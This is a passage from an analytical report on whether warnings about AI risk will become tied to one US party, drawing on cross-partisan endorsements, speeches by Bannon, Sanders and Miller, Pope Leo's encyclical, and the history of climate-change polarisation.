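A list like this could influence readers in two ways. They may look for someone they trust and ignore the rest. Regular listeners to Bannon's podcast would see his name and conclude that people on their own side worry about superintelligence, and Democrats would do the same with Rice. Or readers may notice that the names come from both left and right. If Bannon and Rice agree on a demand, it probably isn't a left-wing or right-wing cause, so readers may stop using party as a guide and judge it on its merits.

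It could also fail if readers react mainly to the signatory they dislike most. Nicholson's experiment on endorsements makes this a serious possibility.

Which of these happens can make a large difference. In the invented numbers from the earlier examples, the warning adds 5 points and the speaker's party either adds 2 or subtracts 6, so the net effect is a gain of 7 points or a loss of 1.

| Who signs, and how readers react (invented numbers) | Republicans | Democrats |
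|---|---|---|
| Only people on the right | +7 | −1 |
| Only people on the left | −1 | +7 |
| Both, and readers notice only the person they trust | +7 | +7 |
| Both, and readers stop thinking about party | +5 | +5 |
| Both, and half the readers notice each kind of signatory | +3 | +3 |
| Both, and readers add up their reactions to the two | +1 | +1 |
| Both, and readers notice only the person they dislike | −1 | −1 |

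The mixed list never opens a gap between the parties, but it may not persuade many people. If readers are equally likely to notice either kind of signatory, the list raises belief by 3 points on average. That is the same as a list from one side alone and less than the same sentence with no names. The mixed list would do better than no names only if more than three-quarters of readers noticed the person they trust. For a campaigner who mainly wants to keep AI from becoming a party issue, a gain of 3 points in each party may still be better than a gain of 7 in one and a loss of 1 in the other.

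Few readers see the whole list, so editors largely decide which names they notice. Transformer put Meghan first and Bannon second in its headline, which gives almost any partisan somebody to dislike. A conservative outlet could match the signers to its readers for the institute by naming only Bannon, Beck and Moore, or undo that match by naming only Meghan. The statement is also very short, so readers have little to react to besides the names.

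### An experiment with endorsements from both parties

*The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) tested something close to the second mechanism. Partisan motivated reasoning means interpreting information to fit one's party loyalty. The experiment varied whom participants believed to be behind a real energy law. Some participants saw no endorsement, and others read that one party supported the law. Others read a bipartisan endorsement, either from the two parties as a whole (consensus) or from only some members of each party (cross-partisan).

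The researchers also encouraged some participants to form an accurate opinion that they could justify, and reminded others of their party loyalty.

People judged the same law differently depending on which party backed it. Asking them to be accurate weakened this tendency, and so did the cross-partisan endorsement, in which each party was split. The consensus endorsement, in which both parties supported the law, did not weaken it, probably because a Republican who hears that both parties support a law can still follow the Republicans. When each party is split, readers can't follow their party and have to think about the law.

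This is encouraging for the institute because its list is much closer to the cross-partisan version. A few people on each side signed, while Trump's White House took the opposite view. Readers might therefore fall back on the content, as Bolsen and colleagues observed. That would correspond to the table row with 5 points in each party, so the list would remove a handicap without adding any persuasive force.

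Like AI, the law was not clearly associated with either party. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked people which party they thought had sponsored it and found no significant differences. They also examined 67 articles on energy policy published in The New York Times and USA Today between June 2008 and about June 2009. About 26 articles (39%) included content about one party, and about 4 (6%) mentioned bipartisanship. If coverage of AI is similar, many more people will read about one party's position than about an alliance like the institute's, whatever effect the alliance has on those who do read about it.

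However, the experiment used unnamed members of each party, about whom most people have no strong feelings. Bannon went to prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena, and few Democrats would see him as just another Republican. If Nicholson is right about named politicians, a list of celebrities and combative political figures probably works less well than the cross-partisan endorsement did in the experiment.

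### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The institute's conference, the Pro-Human Assembly, took place in Washington on September 15, 2026, the day after Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). The program also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders of various denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots (NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026)).

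Sanders spoke first and said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, but "as American as apple pie". He criticized Congress under both parties, but he also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A Republican watching a clip of the speech could easily have heard only the insult to Trump.

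The rest of Sanders's case was one he has made about other industries for decades. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that its executives were spending heavily to defeat candidates who favored "serious guardrails". He also said the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos” y reclaman regulaciones* (2026). Someone who already thinks billionaires have too much power can easily accept that they shouldn't control superintelligence either.

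Bannon attacked the same people, saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating AI at home. He thought Congress would be too slow and asked for executive action, which would mean action by Trump.

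Each remedy suits its intended audience. Republicans commonly object that a slowdown would give China the lead, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said so on CNN a few days earlier. Bannon's plan answers that objection without requiring anyone to trust Beijing. It also lets his listeners support limits on AI without abandoning Trump, who would impose them. Sanders's treaty would appeal more to people who favor diplomacy and fear an arms race.

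Bannon and Sanders gave different messages, so if Bannon persuaded more Republicans, the reason could be who he is or what he proposed. The loyal audiences that make the two men useful could also divide them once Congress had to choose between a treaty and a chip ban. The conference did not produce a joint plan. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, and Sanders went ahead with his and Casar's bill.

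Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) covered the pairing before either man spoke, and few policy conferences can expect such advance coverage. By Afrouzi and colleagues' formula, the surprise of this alliance should help, though less with each repetition. But appearing with Sanders doesn't obviously make Bannon seem more reliable to a Democrat.

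### How Bannon argues to his own side

Bannon made his case on his podcast, *War Room*, long before the conference. In June 2025 he called Amodei, Musk and Altman the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", though he named only three, and said the most irresponsible people were bringing about the most radical transformation in human history (Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025)). He accepted their forecasts and used them as evidence against the three men. A *War Room* listener can therefore believe what Musk says about AI's power while regarding him as part of the danger. The podcast's audience doesn't see Musk as an in-party speaker, though most Republicans may.

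In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time" and asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. He also said "we are summoning the demon", an image Musk had used as a metaphor in 2014. Bannon explained the danger in terms of the Holy Spirit and what makes people human, so his religious listeners can take the phrase more literally. *Silicon Rebellion*, whose writer builds AI tools for a living, says Bannon and the atheist Eliezer Yudkowsky were describing the same threat, an alien intelligence with no feeling for people.

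Other conservatives worry about AI for other reasons. A reporter who appeared on *War Room* described four groups competing for Trump's attention, according to The Daily Signal's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. One, led by Marc Andreessen, wants to speed AI up. The other three oppose it: populists worried about jobs, national security conservatives worried about China, and family groups worried about chatbots and suicide. Extinction is not the main concern of any of these three. Bannon can talk to all of them, which makes him a valuable ally, but it also means that his success as a critic of AI is weak evidence of how many of his listeners fear losing control of it.

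Bannon's willingness to use any argument can hurt his credibility. He often tells reporters that data centers are draining the nation's aquifers. Blaze Media calls the water issue "essentially fake" and says data centers account for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption, most of it for uses other than AI. A listener who learns this from a conservative magazine has some reason to doubt Bannon's other warnings, including those scientists share.

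### Geoffrey Miller's talk to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had commented on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, took tailoring much further when he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, many of them Trump administration staff. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) explained that he went because he thought people working on AI safety, most of whom lean left, were ignoring potential allies in the party that controlled the White House and Congress.

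Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction, which he considered well over 50% likely. But he said people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" by that risk, so he spent most of his talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of left-wing programmers, that husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and that young people would prefer artificial partners to marriage. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and described superintelligence as a false god. He wanted strict laws and treaties, and he wanted people to treat the developers of superintelligence as traitors.

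Kaj Sotala wrote in an online reply that he had expected to welcome the talk, because appealing to conservatives' own values seemed a worthy goal. Instead, he found that much of it demonized people, including many who work on AI safety. He also worried that liberals who heard that AI threatens conservatives might decide it sounds like a good idea, or start to support AI simply because conservatives hate it. He suggested telling the audience that even liberals were alarmed about what chatbots do to relationships, which would make the same point about marriage while presenting liberals as unexpected allies.

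Miller answered that he, too, wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a cause of the left or the right. He thought the way to do this was to find arguments that appeal about equally to people with different values. Conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he talked about those. With liberals he would talk about the gap between future AI trillionaires and everyone who had lost their job. He still defended demonizing the developers, writing that laws and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma was the main power that critics of AI had.

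This is a good defense of tailoring but a weaker defense of the talk. Someone can tell conservatives that AI threatens the dignity of work without insulting anyone, and a liberal who overheard would have no reason to mind. But the lines about leftist programmers work only if liberals don't hear them, and liberals did hear them because reporters covered the conference. One article quoted Miller telling an executive of the software company Palantir that the AI industry was made up of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". Hinton's insult of Trump spread in a similar way. Nobody seems to have asked any liberals how they reacted to Miller, so Sotala's prediction remains a plausible guess.

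Tailoring also raises a question about sincerity. A reader asked whether Miller opposed atheism or was only talking as if he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and now considered himself agnostic. He thought many people in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious audiences. A conservative Christian might appreciate the respect, or might feel used on learning that the man who warned about a false god was agnostic.

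Miller's talk seemed to go well with the audience. He received many questions and follow-up interviews, including one for *War Room*. The crowd also applauded when Bannon said in his closing remarks that he didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. But nearly every speaker who discussed the technology industry was hostile to it, so many listeners may have agreed with Miller before he started. Their reasons also matter, because someone who fears left-wing AI tutors could be satisfied by a conservative chatbot, which wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

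### Pope Leo's encyclical as a religious cue

In May 2026, Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 42,000-word letter on protecting people in the age of AI. It was his first encyclical, a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching. For Catholics, it is an elite cue based on religious authority rather than party. American Catholics are divided between the parties, so Leo, unlike the other warners, can reach many Republicans and many Democrats as one of their own.

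Leo's message is milder than Bannon's. He wrote that AI is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil", though it is "never neutral", according to Elham Tabassi in Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026). He contrasted two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people with a single language built a tower to secure their power, while in the Book of Nehemiah, many groups each rebuilt a section of Jerusalem's wall. Tabassi took this to mean that a few people at the top should not control AI. That argument is closer to the populist complaint about oligarchs than to a prediction of extinction. Catholics who listen to *War Room* hear one religious voice call AI a demon, while the pope, who has more religious authority, says it is not evil in itself.

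Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic in an administration that promotes AI, did not argue with Leo. Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings, recalled him responding, roughly, that the document was what a pope is supposed to produce. A Catholic politician can praise the pope's moral teaching without changing AI policy. Republicans who say scientists should stick to facts draw a similar boundary. Tabassi did not expect the encyclical to drive legislation, but she thought it could bring the question of what AI does for people into an American debate about winning a race.

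An Anthropic representative sat beside Leo at the launch. Trump had called the company radical left three months earlier, so attentive Republicans might have seen the representative's presence as a political signal. Turner Lee questioned whether a company preparing to go public had the same goals as the pope.

### What happened when Pope Francis wrote about climate change

The closest precedent, which researchers have studied in detail, is *Laudato si'*, the June 2015 encyclical in which Pope Francis called for action on climate change. Conservative Catholics saw the leader of their church take a position that most of their political allies rejected. They could resolve the conflict by changing their minds about the climate or by thinking less of the pope.

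For *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and co-authors surveyed 2,755 Americans, including more than 700 Catholics, either shortly before or shortly after Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change came out. Public concern about climate change did not rise overall. People who had heard of the encyclical were more polarized than those who hadn't, with the liberals among them more concerned and the conservatives less. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also gave Francis less credibility on the subject. This suggests that the conflict between the pope's message and their politics hurt his credibility with them more than it changed their minds.

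The study can't prove that the encyclical caused the polarization. People who hear about encyclicals follow the news, and according to Zaller, such people are more divided on partisan issues anyway. Francis's lower credibility is harder to explain that way, because attentive conservative Catholics had no obvious reason to doubt him about climate in particular until he disagreed with them.

Edward Maibach and co-authors reached a more positive conclusion in *The Francis Effect* (2015). They surveyed the same Americans in the spring of 2015 and again in the fall, after Francis had visited the United States. In the fall, 17% of all respondents and 35% of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views on global warming. But people are bad at knowing what has influenced them, as Cohen's welfare experiment showed, and some Catholics may have said yes out of loyalty to a popular pope who had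 just been on television for a week.

An experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and co-authors (2017) avoids both problems because participants were randomly assigned to see the pope or not. Briefly seeing Francis made people more likely to view climate change as a moral issue. Popes may be best at persuading people that a subject is a matter of right and wrong, without changing what they believe about the facts. Leo's encyclical raises moral questions of this kind about dignity and power. But a warning that AI will probably escape human control is a factual prediction, and a pope has no special authority on it.

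Leo also had better timing than Francis, because Democrats and Republicans had already been fighting about the climate for years by 2015. In May 2026 they were about equally worried about AI, and Trump had not yet called the danger a hoax, so a Republican Catholic could agree with Leo without disagreeing with the party. Trump's attack in September made that harder, at least for those who heard it. If the Francis pattern repeats, conservative Catholics who know both Leo's and Trump's positions should come to trust Leo less on AI, but those who know only the encyclical should trust him as much as before.

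To test this, pollsters would have to ask Catholics in each party how much they trust Leo on AI. Measuring his general popularity would not be enough, since conservative Catholics in 2015 could like Francis and still dismiss his views on the climate. Toscano and Stone's survey can't be used to test it either, because it presented Leo's words without his name.

### A test using the real signatures

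The researchers who tested AI messages on the public did not attribute any to Bannon, Beck, Sanders or Miller. Attendance, applause and news coverage show that these men can draw a crowd, but do not measure whether they change people's opinions.

The superintelligence statement would suit such a test well because both conservatives and liberals signed it. Researchers could show everyone the same text with one of four sets of signatures: none, only Bannon and Beck, only Rice and a similar figure on the left, or all four. They would then ask whether superintelligence is dangerous and whether governments should prohibit it. If the version with all four names produced more agreement in each party than the average of the two one-sided versions, readers would be either focusing on the names they trust or treating the issue as nonpartisan. If it produced less, they would be reacting mainly to the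 names they dislike.

Detecting a 4-point difference between two versions within one party takes about 2,450 people in each group, or 19,600 for four versions and two parties. Neighboring outcomes in the table above are only 2 points apart, so telling them apart would take four times as many people. Asking participants afterwards which names they remember would be cheaper. It would be a bad sign for the strategy if Republicans remembered Rice but forgot Bannon.

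## Climate change, where the warnings became tied to one party

Democrats and Republicans once agreed about climate change as closely as they now agree about AI. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) reports that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said in a 1989 Gallup poll that they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. Pollsters have kept asking about it, so climate change is the best-measured case of a scientific warning that became one party's cause.

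Politicians mostly agreed as well. According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Reagan's administration helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarizes climate science, and the Senate approved a UN climate treaty in 1992 without recording individual votes. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored a 1990 expansion of the Clean Air Act. But in 2015, he tossed a snowball on the Senate floor to ridicule talk of record warmth, as Guber recounts in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017).

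### How the gap opened

Since 1997, Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share who said the effects had already begun. The 1997 and 2008 figures come from Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views*, the 2017 figures from Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*, and the 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

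| Effects have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2017 | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| March 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Between 1997 and 2008, Democrats' belief in climate science rose by 30 points and Republicans' fell by only 6. Most of the early gap therefore came from Democrats becoming convinced, though most people describe it as Republicans rejecting the science. The 6-point fall probably understates Republican resistance, because independents also became more convinced over those years, and Republicans might have too if the subject had stayed out of party politics. Republicans moved more than Democrats only after 2017.

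### Whether Al Gore caused the split

Al Gore was Bill Clinton's vice president and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000. In 2006 he released *An Inconvenient Truth*, a successful documentary about climate change, and many people blame him for turning Republicans against the subject.

*An Inconvenient Truth* came too late to have started the partisan split. The gap between the parties on Gallup's question about worry had already reached 27 points by 2001, according to Carmichael and colleagues. It was 24 points in 2006 and 35 in 2008, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014). That 11-point rise fits the claim that the film widened the split, but Gallup usually surveys only about 1,000 people, so a change in the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. Pew also found the gap widening over those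 two years, by 5 points on each of two questions.

Researchers disagree about the effect of Al Gore's film. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale said that existing dislike of Gore put off at least as many people as the film engaged. The Conversation's *Ten years on* quotes Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, as wanting to "close down forever the idea that Al Gore caused the partisan polarisation". Brulle and two co-authors had found in 2012 that public concern rose when The New York Times mentioned the film more often, according to Planetsave. But they measured average concern across the whole public, which would also have risen if the film had convinced many Democrats and repelled a smaller number of Republicans.

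Gore had been a prominent messenger long before the film. In the fall of 1997, he and Clinton campaigned for action on climate change ahead of the Kyoto conference, where governments negotiated limits on greenhouse gases. Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook commissioned surveys just before and just after the campaign, and describe the results in *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources. The share of all Americans who thought the world had been warming barely changed, from 77% to 79%. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats, while among strong Republicans it went from 68% to 69%. The shift on whether warming would continue was among strong Republicans, whose agreement fell from 67% to 55%.

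Nearly all the division appeared among people who said they knew little about global warming. In that group, the gap between strong partisans grew from 1 point to 20, while among people who said they knew more, it grew from 9 to 11. In keeping with Zaller's model, the debate had the largest effect on people with few existing considerations. Most Americans are in a similar position on AI, so a single season of heavy coverage might divide them.

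These surveys covered only about 700 people each. If each included 100 strong Democrats and 100 strong Republicans, the growth in the gap from 4 points to 17 has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap grew on all four questions that Krosnick and colleagues report, so chance is a less likely explanation, though the same people answered all four. The surveys also can't separate Gore's effect from that of prominent Republicans, who were attacking the science during the same months. Gore probably widened the split, but others in both parties also contributed a lot.

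### Democratic messages and Republican ones

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became skeptical largely in reaction to Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls into quarterly measures of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and yearly measures from 1986 to 2014. They compared these with the parties' messages in news coverage, which they tracked using software. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the messages, especially those from Democrats. Because a correlation doesn't prove cause, they also tested party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans. They concluded that people take cues from the party they oppose, as in Nicholson's experiment.

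Evidence on who appeared in the news makes this easier to believe. *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, published in The Conversation, reports that Gore featured in 48% of Fox News stories about climate change in 2006 and 57% in 2007. Inhofe, the best-known Republican skeptic, appeared in none of them in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Democrats' messages were frequent and consistent, while Republicans' were fewer and, until Obama became president, had no clear direction. Republican viewers could therefore learn where the parties stood most easily from Gore.

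Carmichael and colleagues attribute more influence to conservative media. They built separate measures of Democrats' and Republicans' concern about climate change from 145 polls over the same 14 years and compared them with the number of climate stories in various outlets. When the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh's coverage of climate change increased by one standard deviation (a typical quarterly swing), Republicans' concern fell by 0.24 standard deviations and Democrats' rose by 0.39. Limbaugh's show may therefore have provoked a backlash among Democrats that was larger than its effect on Republicans.

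Their other results are harder to interpret. Republicans' concern rose with coverage on the main broadcast networks and fell by the same amount (0.74) with coverage on PBS, the public broadcaster. Equal and opposite estimates for two similar variables often mean that a statistical model can't separate their effects. Economic conditions and war deaths explained 52% of the variation in Republicans' concern, while radio coverage explained 10%. Most of the 52% came from unemployment, with Republicans worrying less about the climate when more people were out of work. The recession that began in late 2007 came soon after Gore's film and overlapped with the Democrats' push for cap and trade, so either study could be attributing some of the recession's effect to party messages. With only 54 usable quarters, Carmichael and colleagues could not test the media and the economy together.

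In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives learned their doubts about climate change from prominent people. In the 1990s, before journalists covered climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Later, the conservatives who followed the news most became the most skeptical. Following the news made no difference to what they thought about evolution, which suggests that their doubts about the climate did not come from a general distrust of science. In an experiment, Tesler found that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. This implies that Republican leaders could have prevented some of the skepticism, regardless of what Democrats said.

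Fossil fuel companies may have influenced the public through those leaders. Merkley and Stecula, writing in The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, see little evidence that the industry's misinformation reached many voters directly. But companies funded conservative think tanks, whose skeptical experts appeared at congressional hearings after Republicans won the House in 1994. Voters who had never heard of these think tanks could still pick up their arguments from Limbaugh or a senator.

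### Leading voters or following them

Tesler's evidence suggests that voters followed politicians and commentators. The timing also suggests this, because the parties in Congress had moved far apart on the environment by the mid-1990s, while in 1997 their voters still agreed about whether warming had begun. But pollsters like Gallup interview different people each time, so their polls can't show whether individuals changed their opinions or their parties. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* acknowledges that some people may choose a party because of their views on the issues.

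Party switching could account for the whole Republican decline but only a small part of the Democratic rise. In 1997, 47 of every 100 Republicans thought warming had begun. If ten of those believers left the party over the next decade, 37 of the remaining 90 Republicans would be believers. That is 41%, the same as Gallup's figure for 2008, without anyone changing their mind about the climate. If all ten joined a group of 100 Democrats, the share of believers in that group would rise only from 46% to 51%, far short of the actual 76%. Party switching also can't explain much of what happened in the fall of 1997, because few people change parties in three months.

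Politicians also respond to voters. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change, as Benegal and Scruggs note in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). Other Republicans could conclude that their voters would punish them for agreeing with Gore. If they then kept quiet or became skeptics, a researcher would see leaders and voters moving together and could easily conclude that the leaders had influenced the voters. To tell who influenced whom, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly, starting before the parties divide, which is still possible for AI.

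### Republicans who corrected the record

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether it matters who corrects false claims about the climate. Some participants read a correction from Republicans, others from Democrats or scientists. Republicans were the most persuasive, whatever the participant's own party, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

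Benegal and Scruggs attribute the result to speaking against interest, which in the immigration experiment helped only with the speaker's own party. The difference may come from the kind of claim, since a Republican who says the planet is warming also gives Democrats new information, that the evidence is strong enough to convince an opponent, while a president's opinion of immigrants doesn't settle any question of fact.

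Real politics has been less encouraging. John McCain sponsored a bill to cap carbon emissions and then became the Republican nominee in 2008. Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would move toward his position. The gap in worry instead grew from 35 points to 42 over the next two years, although McCain's defeat and the recession make his influence harder to judge. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) also reported only small effects from such corrections. A single message from an unexpected Republican may work in a survey but do little against years of opposing messages from others, as Pope Francis found with conservative Catholics.

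### AI in late 2026 compared with climate

No Democrat dominates the warnings about AI as Gore dominated those about the climate. Musk is far more famous than Hinton or Amodei, and Bannon, Cruz and Hawley have all helped spread the alarm on the right. This judgment is based on the best-known names, since nobody seems to have counted how often each party's figures appear in news about AI risk. The situation could also change, because the politicians who want the most drastic laws, such as Sanders, Casar and Warren, are on the left. If coverage shifts from what executives fear to what Congress should ban, Sanders could come to dominate the warnings about AI as Gore did those about the climate.

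Party leaders have only partly taken opposing sides on AI. Trump has called both climate change and the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but prominent Republicans contradict him on AI, and no Democratic leader speaks for the whole party on it. Merkley and Stecula describe the reverse on climate change, where Democrats' messages were clear and Republicans' were muddled. If people react against the clearest message from the other side, Trump's attacks should make Democrats more worried about AI. The partisan gap could then widen without Republicans becoming less worried, much as it did on climate change before 2008.

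Industry money is less one-sided on AI than it was on climate. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and politicians before it disbanded in 2001. In AI, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are major funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor safeguards. Both groups support Republicans and Democrats. This bipartisan support may not last, because fossil fuel companies also had no strong preference for Republicans before the fight over climate policy began.

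Democrats and Republicans are about as divided over climate remedies as over the risk. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more in March 2026, a gap of 56 points. Gallup found a 54-point gap that month on whether the effects of climate change have begun. But the early fights were over remedies, including a failed energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto treaty. Disliking a remedy can make people doubt the problem. The Breakthrough Institute describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who first read about carbon regulation divided more over climate science than people who read an unrelated article. Those who first read about nuclear power or geoengineering divided less.

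Voters in both parties say they worry about the risk of AI and support some rules, but politicians already disagree about remedies. Republicans may start to doubt that people could lose control of AI if they hear about this danger mainly as a reason for Sanders's treaty with China, but might not if the proposed remedy is Bannon's chip ban. Support for rules may also be weak. In 1997, 88% of Americans wanted the government to limit air pollution from businesses, but the share willing to pay higher utility bills for cleaner air fell from 77% to 72% during the debate. Few voters have yet had to consider what they would give up if AI development slowed.

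The environmental impact of AI already divides Americans by party, as older environmental issues do. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, according to UPI (2026). More than half of Democrats did, compared with at most 38% of Republicans. Campaigners who add water use and emissions to their case against AI may gain allies on the left, but they may also lead Republicans to associate the whole subject with climate change.

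### Where the comparison fails

Climate and AI differ most in who gives the warnings. Oil executives did not say on television in the 1990s that their product might end civilization, and no Republican donor of Musk's importance agreed with Gore. Conservatives could therefore treat the climate warnings as an attack by people who had always disliked business. That response doesn't work against Altman or Amodei, though accusing them of advertising their products does. Distrust of big companies can also lead Bannon's followers to fear AI, whereas on climate it mostly helped the left.

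Scientists also agree less about AI than about climate change. By the time the parties had split over climate change, nearly all climate scientists accepted that humans were warming the planet, so a skeptic had to reject the view of almost the whole profession. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control can still cite eminent AI researchers. This makes skepticism easier to defend, but it also gives Republican skeptics less reason to turn against scientists in general, as many did over climate change.

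AI may also produce sudden evidence, like the Hugging Face break-in, while the climate changes slowly enough that people can argue each winter about whether it is warming. But Carmichael and colleagues found that Republicans' concern about the climate fell in quarters with more extreme weather, perhaps because journalists linked the weather to climate change. If the parties divide over AI, a worse incident might not bring them back together.

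The present agreement between Democrats and Republicans about AI is weak evidence of whether they will divide later. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told Congress in 1988 that he was 99% certain the greenhouse effect had arrived, and nine years later the parties had not yet divided over whether warming had begun. Warnings about AI have had a mass audience only since 2023.
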